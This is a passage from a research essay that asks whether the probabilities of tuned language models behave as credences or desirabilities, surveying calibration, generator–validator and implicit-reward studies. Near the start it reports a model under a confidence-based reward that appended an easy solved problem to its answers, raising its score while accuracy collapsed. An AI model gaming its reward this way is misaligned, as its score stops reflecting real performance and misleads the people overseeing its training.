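Hájek and Pettit say that a person who tried to keep to Lewis's thesis would be "epistemically paralysed", unable to change her mind by Bayesian rules. The collapsed model is similar in that adding information to the prompt hardly changes its answer. But the reward, not Lewis's proof, explains the collapse, because agreement earns the maximum reward whether or not the answer is right.

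Zhao and colleagues tested a fixed standard by scoring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. Near step 100, the model in training began to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. When they updated the scorer along with the model, they saw no such exploitation. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about standards that move with the model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, they found that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement all make performance rise and then fall, and that the methods differ only in when the fall comes.

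According to He et al., all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps if the model was already more confident in correct answers and harms it otherwise. They still recommend such rewards for small sets of questions, where training didn't collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

Reports of the collapse differ in detail, but models trained on majority votes and models trained on confidence both became more certain without being right more often. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models trained on majority votes that inserted a consistent but wrong final answer. Their reasoning stayed largely orderly, so they did about as well as before on tests of code and general knowledge. Models trained on confidence put almost all their probability on a few tokens and did worse on those tests.

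Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most probable answer, and that error shrinks quickly as the sample grows. But the most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case a larger sample makes a wrong label more likely. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 79% of samples of 15 and about 95% of samples of 65. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting this second error generally requires outside supervision, since a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

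The reward would have raised the probability of a wrong answer in the same way if the model had favoured it, so it is hard to maintain that the probabilities are beliefs about correctness simply because training produced them. A defender can define "good" as "what the model tends to answer", but then a probability near 1 is a belief about the model rather than about mathematics. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grows each round until a check with an outside tool corrects it. The check gives "correct" a fixed meaning that doesn't depend on the votes, so Lewis's question about desirability arises again.

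## Measurements of what tuned probabilities track

The formula for the tuned distribution describes an optimum that real training only approaches. If a measured probability doesn't behave like a credence or a desirability, the reading may be wrong, or training may not have come close enough to the optimum. We can distinguish these explanations by working out how a perfectly tuned model would do on the same test. If it would fail too, better training wouldn't make the reading correct.

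### How often a probable answer is right

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right, and so on for other probabilities. Later papers often cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) for the finding that tuning harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that tuning makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. This compares two generations of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

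Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did isolate it, using six open models available both before and after tuning. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a 57-subject test. The researchers treated the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence in the four options, sorted these probabilities into ten bins, and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of options that were correct. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

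| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format people normally use with these models added only another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

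Open-ended questions are harder to test because an answer can have many wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This adds up the probabilities of paraphrases, as a credence in an answer requires. In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the small ones. Many tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version trained only to imitate example answers.

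Nakkiran and colleagues start from the loss used to train base models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce this loss, and long training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but their claim that training finds them is partly conjecture. Their theory also covers only questions that resemble the training data. Tuning on rewards or preference comparisons doesn't penalize overconfidence in the same way. Tuning on example answers can also lead to overconfidence, as *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found on MMLU.

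The tuning formula predicts overconfidence. Suppose a base model gives 0.7 to an answer that is right for 70% of a batch of similar questions, and 0.3 to the only alternative. A developer tunes it with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell the questions apart, the ideal tuned probability of the first answer is 0.78 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.84 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The answer is still right only 70% of the time. Stopping training early would leave the probability closer to 0.7, so incomplete optimization doesn't cause this kind of miscalibration.

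*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and testing it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with eight samples per question. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence also varied less, so it was less useful for telling which answers were likely to be right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes a similar point about confidence that a model reports along with its answer. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the reported confidence, so it does nothing to correct high confidence in a wrong answer.

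The evidence on whether tuning harms calibration is mixed. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions, using an approximate measure of confidence. Tuning worsened calibration in five and improved it in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose error fell from 22.0 points to 8.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuning improved the calibration of Qwen3 models under all three of its methods, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for two models from that family. Whether tuning helps evidently depends on the questions and on how researchers measure confidence.

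The choice of score can reverse which model has the lower error. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares BioMistral, a biomedical model, with an instruction-tuned model. When each option was scored by the total log-probability of its tokens, the average error was 23.7 points for the instruction-tuned model and 9.7 for BioMistral. In one prompt format, switching to the average log-probability per token lowered the instruction-tuned model's error from 27.0 to 4.1 and raised BioMistral's from 11.7 to 25.9. The occurrence and goodness readings are both interpretations of the probability of producing the text. Only the total corresponds to that probability, so good calibration of the per-token average doesn't support either reading.

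Even a base model's probabilities can be poor credences about correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the others, the right answer has a probability of 0.4, but anyone who looks at 50 attempts can be almost certain of it.

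Developers can correct some of a tuned model's calibration error afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a base model, Gemma-3-12B, to reduce GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points. But the corrected confidence is no longer the tuned probability, so this result doesn't support either reading.

These results are compatible with the goodness reading if tuned models are simply overconfident, since overconfident people still have credences. But a credence should at least be stable when the question is reworded, and *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than its base model. A credence should also agree with what the model reports when asked whether the answer is correct.

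### Producing an answer and judging it

A model may answer "London" when asked for the capital of France, or it may accept "London" when someone suggests it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes these as failures of generation and verification, and a model can make one mistake without the other. Researchers call the mismatch the generator–validator gap, and some measure it as a difference in accuracy. *UQ* (2025), for instance, reports that the gap between answering and checking widens as models become more capable. A difference in accuracy doesn't show whether the underlying probabilities agree.

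In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared how probable "mammal" is after "A poodle is a kind of" with how probable "Yes" is when the question is whether a poodle is a mammal. They converted each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and calculated the correlation over many such pairs. In one large mismatch, Gemma-2-2B's most probable continuation for a sentence about what olives are was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

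The table gives the correlations for Gemma-2-2B, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The last column gives the correlation for correct answers after the researchers trained the model to rank its "Yes" probabilities in the same order as its answer probabilities.

| Task | All candidate answers | Correct answers only | Correct answers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as poodle and mammal | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
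| Substituting a word in a sentence | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Trivia questions | – | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Last word of a passage | – | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The first column is higher partly because both numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. Among right answers, the probability of producing one only weakly predicts the probability of "Yes". Gemma-2-2B hasn't been tuned to follow instructions, so tuning can't have caused these gaps, but Rodriguez and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for a small tuned Llama model. Closing the gap can also make a model worse. On the trivia questions, it reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma accepted from 64% to 40%.

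It's also doubtful that a model's probability of generating an answer should match its probability of judging that answer correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question that both helium and oganesson answer correctly. A perfect judge would say "Yes" to each with a probability near 1, but a model that writes as people do will say "helium" far more often. The same applies to "heart attack" and a rarer term for it. The paper proposes that a model's answers depend both on which responses it treats as correct and on how common each one is.

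The low correlations among correct answers are therefore partly to be expected from a model that judges well. They count against the goodness reading, which requires the two numbers to be equal. More optimization wouldn't make them equal, because only the probabilities of producing the answers must sum to 1.

A fairer test uses questions with exactly one right option and a single letter for each option. The probabilities of the four letters then sum to at most 1. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models about each option separately, the confidences added up to at least 1.35 on average. The letter probabilities and the confidences must therefore differ by an average of almost 9 points per option, even under the most favourable way of asking. There is also no single judgement for the answer probability to match, since the probability of "True" was on average 15.8 points higher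 when the researchers presented an option as the model's own answer than when they presented it as the user's.

Base models do better on this test, but some of them hardly distinguish the options. For Gemma 3 4B, the calibration error of the "True" probabilities was 2.1 points before tuning and 65.5 after it, in the chat format. A model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have no calibration error. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, would be 0.1875. The base Gemma model scored 0.188, so its judgements were calibrated but contained almost no information about which option was right. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was both calibrated and informative, with an error of 2.7 points and a Brier score of 0.099.

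### Ranking answers by probability and by ratio

If tuned probabilities were desirabilities, a tuned model should give higher probability to the answers people prefer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested four tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of a text. Adjusting for length raised the figures to 53% or 54%.

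Chen and colleagues also calculated what the ideal optimum would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, then

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose three quarters of raters prefer an answer that is a tenth as probable as its rival under the base model. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned odds are 3/10, so a perfectly tuned model still gives the preferred answer less probability than its rival. But the ratio of tuned to base probability is three times as high for the preferred answer.

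The ideal figures in the table are medians over a range of values of $\beta$, and all the figures are adjusted for length.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) | Ideal optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 54 | 98 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 53 | 97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B | 54 | 73 |

For Gemma, 27 of the 46 missing points would remain even with perfect optimization, so most of the shortfall comes from reading probability as desirability. For Zephyr, only 2 of the 46 would remain, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from training. Without the length adjustment, the four models fell 53 to 59 points short of the median ideal.

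Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and found that it rarely reversed a wrong ranking. When it did best on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the base model ranked wrongly. The ratios of tuned to base probability had still generally moved in the right direction. DPO's loss for a pair starts at 0.693 and falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises above the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose rejected answer starts out ten times as probable as the preferred one changes order once the loss falls to 0.585. If the rejected answer starts out $e^{50}$ times as probable, the loss has to fall to 0.007.

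*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, provides a separate test of the ratio reading. They trained two scorers from each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss. The implicit scorer scores an answer by $\beta \log(\pi/p_0)$. The explicit scorer has an extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. The table shows how often each scorer gave the preferred answer the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

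| Training data | Test data | Implicit (%) | Explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| General chat | Chat answers reworded or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another test set | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

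The ratio tracks preferences, though sometimes barely better than chance. It did worse than the explicit score on chat but better when scorers trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The general-chat preferences come from UltraFeedback, a dataset built on AI feedback, so those results measure agreement with an AI judge, and only indirectly with people.

A smaller experiment shows that the ratio can fail on paraphrases. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of scorer to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit scorers were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, so training had reversed their ranking for the new wordings. In the ideal distribution, two wordings with the same reward have the same ratio,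 so paraphrasing would not change the ranking.

Razin and colleagues trace the result to competition between tokens. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could have appeared in its place, including those a paraphrase would use. Longer training on the same replies wouldn't obviously help, because the scorers already ranked all of them correctly. The ideal formula assumes a reward for every possible output, but the training data covered only eight replies, which many distributions fit equally well. The ratio reading can still be true of the ideal distribution, but in a trained network the ratio may partly reflect which wordings were in the data.

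Another of their experiments shows how far the ratio can differ from the tuned probability. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit scorers ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly more often than the explicit scorers, but they never produced a correct route themselves. If the base model gives a correct route a probability of one in a trillion and tuning makes it a hundred times as probable, the ratio is 100, but the tuned probability is only one in ten billion and the route will almost never appear.

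Razin and colleagues also tried scoring an answer by asking the model whether it is good and using the probability of "Yes". They report that their main conclusions about explicit scorers also hold for this method. A model's judgement of an answer may therefore change less under rewording than the ratio does, provided that developers have trained the model to judge.

Some evaluations appear to test the ratio but don't. When the base model isn't available, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the base probability to 1, so the score depends only on the tuned probability. Results for complete answers also may not hold for unfinished ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* notes that developers often fit the ratio to whether the whole answer is correct and then use it to score unfinished answers, which it was never trained to do.

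### Untested predictions

None of these studies tests whether desirability adds or averages when several wordings count as one answer. Tuned probabilities add and ratios average in any network, so an experiment would have to test which one matches people's judgements. Researchers could collect ten wordings of an answer, have people rate each wording and the whole answer, then merge the wordings one at a time. The merged answer should become more desirable with every added wording on the occurrence reading, but stay between the best and worst wordings in desirability on the ratio reading. Nakkiran and colleagues merge wordings, but they compare the total with accuracy, which tests it as a credence.

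The studies also don't compare tuned probability, ratio, reported confidence and human ratings for the same answers. Such a comparison would be most informative for a model with a short list of permitted outputs, a known reward for each and a known $\beta$, because researchers could then calculate the ideal distribution exactly. They could use the model's divergence from that ideal to measure how incomplete the optimization was, and check whether each mismatch shrinks as the divergence approaches zero.
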